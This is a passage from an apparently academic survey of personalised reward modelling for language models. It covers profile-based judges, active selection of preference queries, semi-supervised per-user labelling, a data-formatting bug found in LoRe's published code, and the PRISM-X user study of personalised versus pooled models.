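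### Guessing reasons and testing them

SynthesizeMe, the method of Ryan and colleagues, builds a profile in three steps:

1. The language model reads a prompt and two answers, suggests why the person might prefer one of them, and predicts her choice. The method discards the reasoning if the prediction is wrong. It repeats this in ten trials on random subsets of her pairs, and keeps the set of reasons that best helps to predict other pairs of hers.
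2. The language model turns the surviving reasons into a short persona.
3. With the persona in its prompt, the model goes through her pairs again. Ten more trials select the past choices that work best as examples. The persona and these examples then go into the prompt of the model that judges new answers.

With few pairs, this testing removes fewer bad reasons than one might expect, because a wrong reason still leads to the right prediction about half the time. If the test uses ten of the woman's pairs, a useless set of reasons has a 5% chance of predicting at least eight correctly. With ten independent useless sets, the chance that at least one does so is 43%.

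Ryan and colleagues tested the method on real choices from PRISM and from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. The Chatbot Arena users had a median of seven pairs of answers each. The researchers kept only pairs on which five language-model judges strongly disagreed, so low scores for such judges are partly a result of this selection. The table shows accuracies with Llama 3.3 70B.

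| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with no information about the person | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| Judge with persona | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Judge with selected examples | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Judge with persona and examples | 62.0% | 57.0% |
| Pooled reward model | 71.5% | 63.5% |
| Pooled reward model with persona | 72.2% | 64.0% |

At this size, the examples account for the whole gain. Personas did help a smaller judge, Llama 3.1 8B. Its accuracy on Chatbot Arena rose from 53.7% to 59.2% when it used an instruction for writing personas that the researchers had optimised with the 70B model. The pooled reward model, which had learned from thousands of other choices in the same datasets, beat every prompted judge, and adding personas to it changed accuracy by less than the margin of error. Profiles placed in a prompt also did poorly for the returning participants in PRISM-X.

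Written profiles have a practical advantage over latent vectors because other models can use them, while a latent vector works only with the model that learned to use it. For example, GPT-4o-mini predicted PRISM choices better with prompts that a 3B Llama model produced. *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (2026) reports that preference summaries from one domain still helped a separate model in another domain.

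### A new profile for each situation

A single persona can't easily represent someone who wants different things in different situations. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore has a model write a new profile for every prompt. The model reads three of the person's past choices and the current question, describes what the person probably wants, and lists criteria with weights that add up to 100. When one PRISM participant asked for music, the model gave creativity a weight of 10. When the same person asked about moral responsibility, it dropped creativity and gave philosophical engagement a weight of 15. The model then scores each answer against the criteria.

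P-GenRM first learns to imitate profiles and scores written by OpenAI's o3. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for giving the chosen answer the higher score, and for writing criteria that match the person's stated or inferred wishes. The last stage adds harder pairs. After the first stage alone, the 8B model reached 66.8% on Chatbot Arena, slightly below a pooled reward model, and 57.1% on PRISM, about 6 points below the pooled model. So the written format alone doesn't explain the full model's results.

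A language model that writes the same person's profile twice will produce two different texts, and their scores may disagree. P-GenRM can average over m profiles of the person and over n profiles of similar people:

$$s(y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i(y) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j(y)$$

To find similar people, it groups all the written profiles into 50 clusters, then takes the nearest users within the person's cluster.

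Averaging over her own profiles removes only some of the error. All of them rest on the same three choices, so they share whatever is misleading about those choices. If $V_c$ is the variance of this common error in the gap between two scores, and $V_s$ is the variance from one profile to the next, the average has an error variance of

$$V_c + \frac{V_s}{m}$$

Suppose both variances are 1, the true gap is 1 and the errors are normally distributed. One profile then ranks the two answers correctly 76% of the time, eight profiles 83%, and infinitely many 84%. Sampling more profiles makes the judgement more repeatable but adds no new information about the person.

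The second sum is a form of shrinkage. It gives similar people half the total weight, no matter how many choices the person has made. The table shows the results for 8B models on real choices.

| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| P-GenRM, one profile | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| 8 own profiles | 73.6% | 65.8% |
| 16 own profiles | 73.9% | 66.7% |
| 32 own profiles | 75.6% | 67.7% |
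| 16 own profiles and 8 similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| 16 own profiles and 16 similar users | 72.6% | 64.6% |
| 8 similar users only | 66.9% | 57.7% |

Averaging helped, but the gain came later than expected from the formula. The shape of the curve is uncertain because standard errors were up to 1.9 points on Chatbot Arena and about 0.7 on PRISM. Adding eight similar users raised accuracy slightly. Accuracy fell with sixteen, probably because the extra eight were less similar, since the formula gives sixteen users the same total weight as eight.

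In the last row, replacing the person's own profile with those of eight similar people lowered accuracy by 6 to 8 points, which is evidence that the profiles contain information specific to that person. If the other people's profiles were written for different questions, that may explain some of the loss.

It is harder to explain how three choices can reveal so much. On Chatbot Arena, P-GenRM reached 59.8% with one pair per person, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. Knowledge of someone's taste should build up gradually, so a jump of eight points at the third pair and no gain at the fourth suggests that something about the training also contributed. On PRISM, the prompts can include participants' own statements of what they want and their ratings of how much different qualities matter, so the model may have more information than three choices provide.

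### Profiles from writing samples

*PersRM-R1* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses one sample of the person's writing instead of her choices. The model reads the sample and two new texts, reasons about tone and phrasing, and scores how well each text matches the sample's style.

The researchers built about 17,200 training pairs for PersRM-R1 from news articles, emails and essays by 63 authors. The preferred text in each pair was either another piece by the same author or a copy of the author's text with up to six words replaced by synonyms. The rejected text came from another author or from a language model, which sometimes imitated the author. A larger model, Qwen2.5 72B, wrote the reasoning for each pair, and the researchers kept it only if it favoured the preferred text. They first trained PersRM-R1 to imitate this reasoning, then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for ranking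 the pair correctly, 0 for ranking it wrongly and −1 for badly formatted output.

For authors not used in training, the 7B version was right on 93.8% of pairs from news articles and 94.6% from the mixed collection, up from 77.6% and 75.8% before training. It reached 92.3% on unfamiliar genres such as blogs and chat logs. Using three samples instead of one raised these figures by at most half a percentage point. Llama 3.1 70B did about equally well without special training.

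The authors were real people, but none of them chose between answers. The test measures whether a model recognises someone's style, and people don't necessarily want a chatbot to write the way they do. The standard test also has only 334 pairs from five authors, so it covers little variety of style.

### What knowing the person's criteria would add

A profile can fail because the model has too little information about the person or because it can't apply the information it has. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) separates these two causes. It uses 2,830 questions that people had posted online, each with the poster's explanation of what they needed. Earlier work had turned these explanations into lists of criteria. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met the criteria and one that deliberately avoided them.

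Without a profile, strong reward models picked the intended answer about 70 to 75% of the time, and none exceeded 76%. Gemini 3 Flash scored between 72% and 76%, depending on the subject, and between 97.8% and 99.1% when given the true criteria. Because the same model made both sets of judgements, the gap of more than 20 points comes from missing information about the person. Gemini had also written the answers, which could have made them easier for it to recognise. But Qwen2.5 32B, given the same criteria, agreed with human raters on which answer better met them in 97.5% of pairs.

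The scores without a profile are well above chance because many people's criteria overlap with general quality. Human raters gave the rejected answers 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the chosen ones. Simple classifiers that used only stylistic features, such as sentence length and common function words, reached 61 to 65%.

A person's past questions are a poor substitute for their criteria unless a model interprets the questions first. Adding up to ten past questions to the prompt made general reward models less accurate. Ma and colleagues then trained a separate model to infer the person's criteria from those questions. Judges given the inferred criteria regained the lost accuracy and were often more accurate than with no profile.

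These pairs test preferences that somebody had put into words, and the people who asked the questions never chose between the answers. Real choices also depend on tastes that a person may be unable to describe. When Zhang and colleagues gave o3 information about real PRISM participants, its accuracy was 64.0% with an inferred persona and 64.2% with the participant's own statement of how an AI should behave, compared with 62.4% with no information. Combining the persona, the statement and the participant's ratings of different qualities raised it to 66.2%. Even an accurate record of what people say they want may therefore leave most of their choices unexplained.

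### Plausible stories and stereotypes

A profile can seem accurate even if it would describe almost anyone. Ryan and colleagues compared personas with the wishes PRISM participants had written down before using the chatbots. GPT-4o-mini judged that 56.1% of the 70B model's personas strongly matched the right participant, but 46 to 47% also matched a participant picked at random. So most of the agreement comes from wishes that many people share, such as accuracy and clear structure.

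Language models also add details without evidence. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 simulated people and asked for personalised texts, such as a gift suggestion or a description of the person's home. Between 35% and 49% of the models' claims about the person lacked adequate support. On average, 10.5% of claims were stereotypes based on a group or occupation, and 31.1% were invented. The share of unsupported claims ranged from 27% for gifts to 58% for homes. When Sun and colleagues asked the models to list their inferences with a reason for each, the share fell to between 0.7% and 4.6%. This result favours methods in which the model writes out its reasons, such as SynthesizeMe, although choices between answers are more ambiguous evidence than facts such as someone's job.

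Stereotypes do the most harm to people who don't fit them. In *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), which uses simulated users, GPT-5 models were only 40 to 55% accurate when inferring preferences from hints in past conversations. The tested models were less accurate for preferences that contradicted the stereotype.

Other errors come from misreading real evidence. *ProcessPrefBench* (2026) describes a user who cared about how an object is used and by whom. Three models recorded a related preference for credible data instead, and the resulting answer carefully followed the wrong standard. A profile's text can also contradict its scores. In one of P-GenRM's published examples, the user's weight on values "jumps to 30" for ethical topics in the written analysis, but the scoring rubric gives values and tone a weight of 5.

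Letting people read their profiles should help to catch such errors, but their approval is weak evidence of accuracy. In *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026), over 80% of surveyed users said that a written label summarised their video history very or extremely closely. Complaints included missing interests, outdated ones and conclusions drawn from occasional viewing. Wojtowicz and colleagues let people accept or remove the model's inferences after each choice, and compared approval with prediction. On moral dilemmas, this feedback raised accuracy by 4.5 points. On films, people clearly preferred the profiles that used their feedback, but those profiles didn't predict their choices any better.

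## Choosing which questions to ask

If a person will compare only twenty pairs of answers, the system should show her pairs that reveal something about her preferences. A random pair often doesn't, because one answer may be so much better that nearly everyone picks it, or she may like both equally and choose at random.

### How much an answer reveals

Suppose a system has several candidate sets of reward weights for a person and a probability for each. The mutual information between her next answer y and her weights w is the amount by which we expect the answer to reduce our uncertainty about w:

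$$I(y;w) = H(y) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H(y \mid w)\big], \qquad H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

H is the entropy of a choice that goes one way with probability p. It is 1 bit when both options are equally likely and 0 when the choice is certain. The first term is our uncertainty about her answer now, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if we knew her weights. So a good question is one whose answer we can't predict now but could predict if we knew her weights.

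The table works this out for two equally likely types of user.

| Question | Type 1 picks A | Type 2 picks A | Uncertainty now | Uncertainty if we knew the type | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer is clearly better | 95% | 95% | 0.286 bits | 0.286 bits | 0 bits |
| Both types are indifferent | 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| The types differ slightly | 55% | 45% | 1 bit | 0.993 bits | 0.007 bits |
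| The types differ strongly | 90% | 10% | 1 bit | 0.469 bits | 0.531 bits |

One answer to the 90/10 question makes us 90% sure of her type. Reaching the same confidence with 55/45 questions would take about 88 answers on average. A question's value also depends on what we already know. After one answer to a 90/10 question, a second 90/10 question is worth only 0.21 bits.

A system that chose questions only by how hard their answers are to predict would rate the question on which both types are indifferent as highly as the 90/10 question. Choosing questions by mutual information avoids this mistake.

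To choose questions by information, a system keeps a sample of weight vectors that fit the answers so far. It computes the expected information from each available pair, asks about the pair with the most, updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule and repeats. In simulated control tasks, this halved the number of questions VPL needed.

### Hard comparisons

Random errors make a question less informative, and people probably make more of them when a comparison is hard, for example when two long answers differ in one subtle way. Suppose such a comparison would divide the two types 90/10 if everybody read carefully, but 20% of choices flip. The split becomes 74/26, and the information falls from 0.53 to 0.17 bits. An easy question that divides the types only 75/25 then gives more information, 0.19 bits, but a system that ignores the flips would still ask the hard one.

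Telling people what to look at may make a hard question easier. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) tests this with robots that learn from demonstrations and then ask people to compare two movements. The robot works out which features the demonstrations left unclear, such as the distance it should keep from a person. It discards its beliefs about those features, so that the information criterion favours questions about them, and asks the person to focus on them. In simulation, discarding these beliefs did up to 30.8% better than standard question selection when there were few questions. In a user study, discarding the beliefs and telling people what to focus on each improved the learned rewards, and doing both helped more.

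Asking someone to focus on one feature also changes what we can learn from their choice. If we ask the woman to compare two chatbot answers only on warmth, her choice can show that she likes warmth, but not how much detail she would give up for it.

### Building a pair instead of searching for one

Searching for the best pair becomes slow as the number of items grows, since 500 items form 124,750 pairs. Info-Synth, the method of Nadagouda and colleagues, instead calculates what the best pair would look like. It describes the person by an ideal point and approximates the current belief about that point by a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. The two terms of the mutual information then determine the pair:

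- Uncertainty about the answer is highest when the midpoint of the two items lies at μ, which makes both answers equally likely.
- Uncertainty given the person's ideal point is lowest when the items differ along the direction in which the belief is widest.
- A one-dimensional search finds the best distance between the items. Each item lies roughly $\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}$ from μ, so the pairs move closer together as the system learns.

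If the belief has a standard deviation of 2 for length and 1 for warmth, the two items should differ only in length, and each should be about 2.2 units from the current best guess.

The search finds a moderate distance because this method models answers as less reliable when both items are far from the ideal point. Suppose the ideal point is equally likely to be one unit to either side of the midpoint, and the noise parameter $\sigma_0$ is again 0.5. Items one unit to either side of the midpoint give 0.47 bits of information, items three units away give 0.30, and items ten units away give 0.05. Under an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, the widest pair would give the most information, nearly one bit.

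The result is a pair of points in an embedding space, which people can't read. When the available texts are fixed, Nadagouda and colleagues therefore use a quick formula to discard pairs unlike the ideal pair, then compute the information only for the rest. They tested this on the stored choices of three Reddit TL;DR labelers, who had each judged between 837 and 1,874 pairs. Computing the information for 60% of the pairs gave about the same accuracy as a full search and took less time. Computing it for 20% was faster still but needed slightly more questions to reach the same accuracy. In tests with simulated users, building pairs freely located the ideal point better than using random pairs, but those users answered according to the response model that Info-Synth assumes.

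### Uncertainty in a neural reward model

A neural reward model has far more weights than a person has answers, which makes it hard to represent a belief about them. Even a small network with two hidden layers of 64 units has over 4,000 weights, and their covariance matrix has more than 16 million entries. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, reduce the problem to 200 numbers, z:

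$$\theta = Az + \theta_*$$

The system first trains the network on eight labelled pairs and saves its weights at 200 points during training. The final weights become $\theta_*$, and the main directions in which the weights moved become the columns of A. The system keeps a normal distribution over z and updates it after each answer with an extended Kalman filter, an engineering method for tracking a changing quantity. More surprising answers shift the mean further. To choose a question, the system draws 100 values of z, turns each into a full reward model, and picks the pair whose answer should be most informative.

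Zhou and Biyik tested this on 12 simulated control tasks, in which a program compared pairs of movements and got 5 to 15% of them wrong. After the eight initial pairs, each method asked 60 questions from a pool of 150,000. The score measured how well the reward model predicted further comparisons over the course of learning. For the subspace method, choosing questions by information improved the score by only 0.01 over random questions, which could be chance (p = 0.077). For an ensemble of five separately trained networks, it improved the score by 0.12. The subspace method with random questions still scored about 0.04 higher than the ensemble with chosen ones, so changing how the model learned from each answer helped more than choosing the questions.

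Choosing questions didn't help any of the five methods tested when the labels came from real people. The labels came from many crowd workers, and a single reward model can't represent their differing tastes, so the test doesn't settle whether choosing questions helps to learn one person's taste.

### A few questions about one prompt

A system that only needs a good answer to the current prompt doesn't have to learn all of someone's preferences. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) introduces UserAlign, which generates 20 text answers or 40 images for a prompt and finds the one the person likes best. At each step, it asks the person to compare the current favourite with the answer that could beat it by the largest margin under any preference weights that are still plausible. It can stop when no answer could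 beat the favourite by more than a set amount.

To ask fewer questions, UserAlign treats every choice as error-free and rules out all weights that contradict it. If each choice had a 10% chance of contradicting the person's true weights, ten choices would rule those weights out 65% of the time. The final answer may still be good, because many different weights lead to the same answer.

Pădurean and colleagues tested UserAlign with 960 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Some chose by their own taste, and others chose as a persona would. The table shows how often people preferred the selected answer to the model's default one.

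| Task | Comparisons | Own taste, random pairs | Own taste, UserAlign | Persona, random pairs | Persona, UserAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food advice | 5 | 73.3% | 79.2% | 71.7% | 82.5% |
| Food advice | 10 | 76.7% | 85.8% | 78.3% | 89.2% |
| Images | 10 | 78.3% | 79.8% | 75.6% | 81.7% |
| Images | 20 | 79.2% | 82.4% | 81.5% | 90.0% |

Using half as many comparisons, UserAlign did at least as well as random pairs in every case. The evidence is weaker for people who followed their own taste, because each figure has a standard error of about 3 to 4 points and none of those four differences is convincing by itself. Asking questions at all mattered more than choosing which pairs to show, since an answer picked at random from the pool beat the default only 42 to 44% of the time for these people.

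### When a question is worth asking

Sessions in that study lasted 7.5 minutes on average, and participants received $1.80 each. Few people would spend that long on one dinner suggestion, and UserAlign doesn't reuse what it learns for the next prompt.

A question can also pay for itself over many later tasks, as Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, argue for web agents, AI systems that book travel or shop for a person. Suppose a question about seat preference costs the user 0.15 in effort, and knowing the answer improves each flight booking by 0.05. An agent that weighs the cost against the current task never asks, however often the person flies. Over four bookings, though, the answer is worth 0.20. In general, the value of learning a preference m is

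$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \Delta U(\tau_k; m)\Big] - C(m)$$

where ΔU is the gain on a future task $\tau_k$, and the cost C covers both the effort of answering and the risk of disclosing personal information. If each use brings the same gain, the question pays once the expected number of uses exceeds the cost divided by the gain, here three.

Changing preferences reduce this value. If there is a 20% chance that the person's taste changes between one booking and the next, four bookings are worth 0.148, and the question is no longer quite worth asking. The estimate used by Wang and colleagues does not account for such changes.

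One agent estimates how much learning each unknown preference would help by trying it on 48 sample tasks, then multiplies the gain by how often it expects such tasks. The test used 180 synthetic users with 27 attributes each. Of the preferences worth learning that the agent could ask about within its question limit, 34.4% were worth learning only because they would be used repeatedly over 20 tasks. The agent learned 80.3% of these, compared with 5.1% for an agent that judged questions by how much they would help with the current task.

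The new rule's overall benefit was small. Over ten tasks, each scored from 0 to 1, it totaled 6.76 after subtracting penalties for asking, compared with 6.66 for the current-task rule and 6.29 for asking nothing. Asking everything took 13.5 questions per user and scored only 4.92. The new rule also asked too many questions. A planner that knew the future and the hidden answers would have learned only 44.9% of the preferences that needed repeated use. The users were synthetic and answered exactly, and the penalties were assumptions, so it is unclear how much asking is worthwhile for real people.

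### Learning from answers nobody has judged

A developer can also leave the person alone and use responses without labels, which cost her no time. Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PerSPL*, let a per-user model label such responses itself. PerSPL, short for Personalized Semi-supervised Preference Learning, works in rounds:

1. It trains a reward model on everyone's labelled pairs, with a penalty that pulls the average score of each pair towards zero.
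2. For each person, it estimates how likely a response with a given score is to be one she would choose, using the scores of the responses she chose and rejected.
3. It scores unlabelled responses, marks those with a high probability as liked and those with a low one as disliked, and drops the rest.
4. It trains a new reward model on the real and the invented labels together, then repeats the labelling.

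Without the penalty, scores for different prompts aren't comparable. Two answers about cooking might score 101 and 100, and two about grief 1 and 0. Both pairs are in the right order, but the rejected answer about cooking scores far above the chosen answer about grief. Centring changes both pairs to 0.5 and −0.5, so one threshold can work for all prompts.

The table shows accuracy for unseen users. HelpSteer2 is a dataset of human ratings on five qualities, such as correctness, and its simulated users weight these qualities differently.

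| Dataset | Who chose | Pairs per newcomer | Pooled model | Best earlier method | PerSPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM | Simulated users | 9 | 89.0% | 94.0% | 95.5% |
| HelpSteer2 | Simulated users | 10 | 63.2% | 70.9% | 71.2% |
| Reddit TL;DR | Real trained labelers | 50 | 64.3% | 69.8% | 70.1% |
| Chatbot Arena | Real people | 12 | 78.1% | 78.4% | 81.0% |

The Chatbot Arena result is based on only 19 newcomers. On HelpSteer2 and Reddit TL;DR, Xu and colleagues found that using the unlabelled responses raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.8 points for seen users and by at most 0.6 points for newcomers. Without the centring penalty, using them lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 6.5 points for seen users and by 1.1 to 7.1 points for newcomers.

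Invented labels contain no new evidence about a person's taste, so they can reinforce an early mistake. If the woman's twenty choices wrongly suggest that she loves long answers, PerSPL may mark hundreds of long answers as liked, and training the next model on those labels strengthens the mistake. PerSPL limits this risk by giving the real choices 60 to 80% of the weight in training, dropping uncertain labels and starting each round from a fresh model, but none of these steps can detect a mistake that agrees with her recorded choices.

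The probabilities may also be too confident, because PerSPL estimates them from the same pairs that trained the reward model. LoRe, whose design PerSPL shares, overfitted badly on the choices in Community Alignment. A model that overfits like this would assign high confidence to nearly every response, so the filter would drop few wrong labels.

When 20% of the choices in PersonalLLM were flipped, unlabelled responses still raised accuracy by 3.2 points, or by 0.7 points when they came from language models absent from the labelled data. But random flips partly cancel out across many pairs, unlike a consistent habit such as picking the longer answer. On HelpSteer2, PerSPL's lead over MRM was largest, at 6.7 points, when half of all choices were flipped. At that rate the choices contain no information about people's preferences, so the 6.7-point lead can't come from learning them.

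## Whether per-user models predict and please real people

Researchers usually test a new method on data they chose themselves, which makes studies hard to compare. Dong and colleagues trained reward models in several ways on the same three datasets, with Llama 2 7B as the base model. They compared a pooled model, a separate model for each person, VPL, GPO and three simpler methods: adding the user's ID to the prompt, learning a set of vectors for each user as P-DPO does, and giving a language model the person's three most relevant past choices.

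### Gains follow disagreement

| Dataset | Who chose | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs on which at least 30% dissent | Accuracy of a majority vote for each person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated users | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| PersonalLLM | 8 simulated users | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 5 real trained labelers | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |

The vectors learned for each user gave the best results overall, and separate models came second, up to 6% behind. Where users disagreed strongly, the gap between methods reached 36%. The method that put past choices in the prompt was close to chance on all three datasets. On Reddit TL;DR, the only dataset with real people, every other method was about as accurate as the pooled model.

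Dong and colleagues conclude that the gains are larger in datasets with more room for personalization. That conclusion rests on only three datasets, and the two with large gains are also the two with simulated users. The amount of disagreement can't fully explain the gains, since TL;DR has more strongly contested pairs than PersonalLLM but smaller gains. In PersonalLLM, one simulated user departs from the majority so regularly that a majority vote predicts that user's choices only 33% of the time, and a model can learn such a pattern. The TL;DR labelers all agree with the majority about equally often, so much of their dissent could be noise.

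Average accuracy does not show how differently the methods performed on that unusual user. The pooled model failed to predict the user's choices, a separate model succeeded, and the learned vectors only partly succeeded. Separate models are therefore a strong baseline, but these were trained on thousands of pairs per user.

For new users, the researchers tried 30, 100 and 300 pairs. GPO came close to the accuracy of separate models trained on each user's full data, while using the model of the most similar existing user barely improved on the pooled model. These new users came from PersonalLLM, so they were simulated and never contradicted themselves. On P-SOUPS, GPO didn't improve even with more training data. For real new users in PRISM, Cai and colleagues found GPO exactly as accurate as a pooled model.

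### Separating shared taste from personal taste

When a per-user model beats a pooled one, the personal part need not be the reason, because the two models usually differ in other ways as well. Eldagla and colleagues built a method that can separate the two. Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD) uses shared reward functions V, as LoRe does, but splits each person's weights into a population part $\bar{w}$ and a personal part $\delta_u$:

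$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^\top V(\bar{w} + \delta_u)$$

A separate penalty limits the size of each of the two parts. After training, the researchers set every $\delta_u$ to zero and measure held-out accuracy again to see how much of it came from the personal part.

For 200 real Community Alignment annotators, accuracy changed by only −0.07 ± 0.19 percentage points. Removing the penalty on the personal part, which might have been too strong, didn't help. Neither did looking only at the 37 people with at least 250 pairs. On PRISM, a person's own weights predicted their choices no better than the weights of another participant picked at random.

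The loss of 1.2 points for newcomers with five pairs, mentioned earlier, could be chance, because it varied by 1.3 points across three runs.

The population part, by contrast, worked well for people it wasn't fitted to. Eldagla and colleagues divided 941 Community Alignment annotators into two halves and fitted each separately. Weights from the first half predicted the second half's choices with 67.0% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the second half's own weights. But the population weights seem partly specific to the dataset. Those fitted to PRISM reached only 59.8% on Community Alignment, below the original reward model's 63.6%.

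Better shared functions could account for much of the one- or two-point gains that MRM and VRF achieved on PRISM. Testing the models with the personal part switched off would show how much.

### Whether the method could have missed something

A method may find no personal taste even when it exists, so Eldagla and colleagues planted preferences in the data and checked whether RBD recovered them. First, they simulated 60 users with different tastes who all judged the same responses. Then they altered the embeddings of real PRISM responses so that two groups of users had opposite preferences along a randomly chosen direction.

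| Data | Each person's own weights | One set of weights for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 60 simulated users | 91.1% | 52.2% |
| PRISM with a planted preference | 87.7% | 57.3% |
| PRISM with nothing planted | 54.2% | 57.3% |

The method recovered the preference planted in PRISM from 15 pairs per user, so small samples don't always make personal weights useless. However, the planted preference was very strong, with a length half that of the typical difference between two responses' embeddings. If such a difference pointed in a random direction in 4,096 dimensions, only about 1/64 of its length would lie along any one axis. The planted component was roughly thirty times that size.

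Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences may be weaker or take another form. Weak ones would be easy to miss, because small personal differences barely change accuracy. Suppose people's reward gaps follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and a tenth of the variance comes from personal taste. Under Bradley–Terry, a model with everyone's exact rewards would predict 67.5% of choices, and a model with only the shared part would predict 66.5%. A real model must also estimate the personal weights from limited data. With eight shared functions and about 135 training pairs per person, the earlier shrinkage formula implies that it would gain only about 0.3 of that one percentage point, which would barely stand out from the variation between runs.

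RBD may also be unable to represent some people's preferences. It assumes that reward is a weighted sum of the embedding's features, so it can't learn that someone likes detail only in answers to technical questions unless the embedding already has a feature for that combination. The embedding also comes from a reward model trained on pooled choices. Differences that matter to only a few people would have had little effect on that training, so the embedding may not preserve them.

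So people may still have individual tastes, but the result makes it unlikely that a developer could gain much by fitting linear personal weights to data like these. A weak taste that adds a third of a point to accuracy would hardly change which answers a person receives.

### The formatting error in LoRe's code

Eldagla and colleagues used LoRe as a baseline and found a serious fault in its published code. The data preparation script stored each chosen response as plain text and each rejected response as a list, so rejected responses reached the reward model with brackets, quotation marks and commas around them. A model could identify the chosen response from the punctuation alone. Held-out accuracy didn't expose the problem, because the held-out pairs had the same punctuation.

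With the error in place, accuracy was about 98%. After the researchers formatted both responses in the same way, it fell to about 59%, no better than the frozen reward model on which LoRe builds. They also dropped 151 turns that had no rejected response, where the old script had put an empty pair of brackets. A separate fault made the code pull its reward functions towards a column from an internal layer of the reward model instead of towards the final layer.

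In the LoRe paper, Bose and colleagues reported 71.0% accuracy on PRISM, not 98%. After corresponding with them, Eldagla and colleagues attributed the gap between the published accuracy and their own to the formatting error. It is unclear how the error would have produced exactly this result, because the punctuation was the same for everyone and should have helped a pooled model just as much. The published pooled model reached only 61.0% for unseen users.

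The known error concerns PRISM. Bose and colleagues also reported that LoRe beat the pooled model by 2.4 to 6.2 points for unseen real labelers in Reddit TL;DR and by 3.0 to 6.9 points for unseen simulated users in PersonalLLM. No evidence so far links the error to those results, but Cai and colleagues later measured a lead of less than one point on Reddit TL;DR.

Rezk, Pan and colleagues had already noted in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (2025) that the published code doesn't reproduce the PRISM results because of a fault in data preparation. They trained two versions of LoRe on PRISM and obtained accuracies of 56.5% and 60.3% for unseen users, close to the corrected figure. It is not established which later papers reused the faulty script. Cai and colleagues wrote their own, but readers of any other comparison on PRISM would need to check how it prepared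 the data, particularly if it reports an accuracy far above 60% for LoRe.

### Asking the same people again

Predicting stored choices is only part of the task, since people also have to like what a personalised model writes. For PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues had 530 PRISM participants compare four models:

- The base model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct without further training.
- The pooled model was the same model after DPO on everyone's PRISM ratings.
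- The personalised model was trained with P-DPO on the same ratings and used each participant's own vectors.
- The prompted model received a description of the participant in its prompt. It had 8 or 70 billion parameters, and the description contained either demographic facts alone or also a summary that GPT-4o had written from the person's PRISM data.

Every participant completed four rounds: one on any subject, one on their values, one on something controversial and one on their emotional wellbeing, which PRISM had not included. In each round, they wrote an opening message, read the four models' answers side by side and picked a favourite. They then talked with all four models for at least two minutes before ranking and rating them. The models had neutral names such as "Model A" and appeared in random positions on the screen.

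| Model | Favourite first answer | Rating compared with base, out of 100 | Weekly price compared with base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Base | 22.0% | – | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

The last column shows how much more or less participants said they would pay for a weekly subscription. No money changed hands.

Both tuned models clearly beat the base model but differed little from each other. The personalised model's ratings were 1.46 points higher than the pooled model's, which was significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.035). Its lead in first answers was not quite significant after the same correction (p = 0.054). In a choice between only those two models, the personalised one would have won about 53% of the time. When participants ranked the models after the full conversations, the two didn't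 differ significantly in how often they came first.

About three quarters of the improvement in ratings therefore came from training on other people's preferences as well as the participant's own. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the pooled model may already be partly personalised. If participants returned to subjects they had discussed before, the model could have used what it learned from their earlier choices, without being given their identities.

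The two-year gap could have weakened the personal vectors, although participants' stated wishes had changed little. The experiment also tests only one way of learning from a person's ratings. A method that made better use of the same data might have achieved a larger gain.

Participants also picked the first answer that felt most personalised, and in 79.4% of rounds it was also the one they liked best. People may call an answer personal just because it is good. A developer who asks users whether an assistant seems to know them would probably get favourable responses even for a pooled model.

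The prompted model's poor result may not apply to current assistants. The researchers used small models and did not optimise the prompts, and they expect prompting to work better with stronger models. Still, the prompted model did worse than the base model, so adding a description of someone to a prompt can make answers less appealing.

### Longer answers and more flattery

The tuned models also wrote more. Their first answers averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the base model and 262 for the prompted one. From the odds ratio of 1.57 per 100 characters mentioned earlier, we can estimate how much length alone would have contributed:

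| Model | Length compared with base | Odds ratio expected from length | Observed odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | About +49 characters | 1.25 | 1.46 |
| Pooled | About +49 characters | 1.25 | 1.31 |
| Prompted | −44 characters | 0.82 | 0.80 |

Length could explain almost all of the prompted model's disadvantage and most of the pooled model's advantage. This estimate is rough because 355 characters is the average for the two tuned models together, and longer answers may also contain more useful material.

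Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length in a regression and reached a similar conclusion. The personalised model kept a significant advantage over the base model in first choices, rankings and ratings, while the pooled model's advantage shrank more. They take this as evidence that personal vectors capture more than a taste for long answers. The evidence is indirect because both models were compared with the base model, and one can have a clearer lead over the base model without differing significantly from the other. Giving some participants another person's vectors would be a more direct test.

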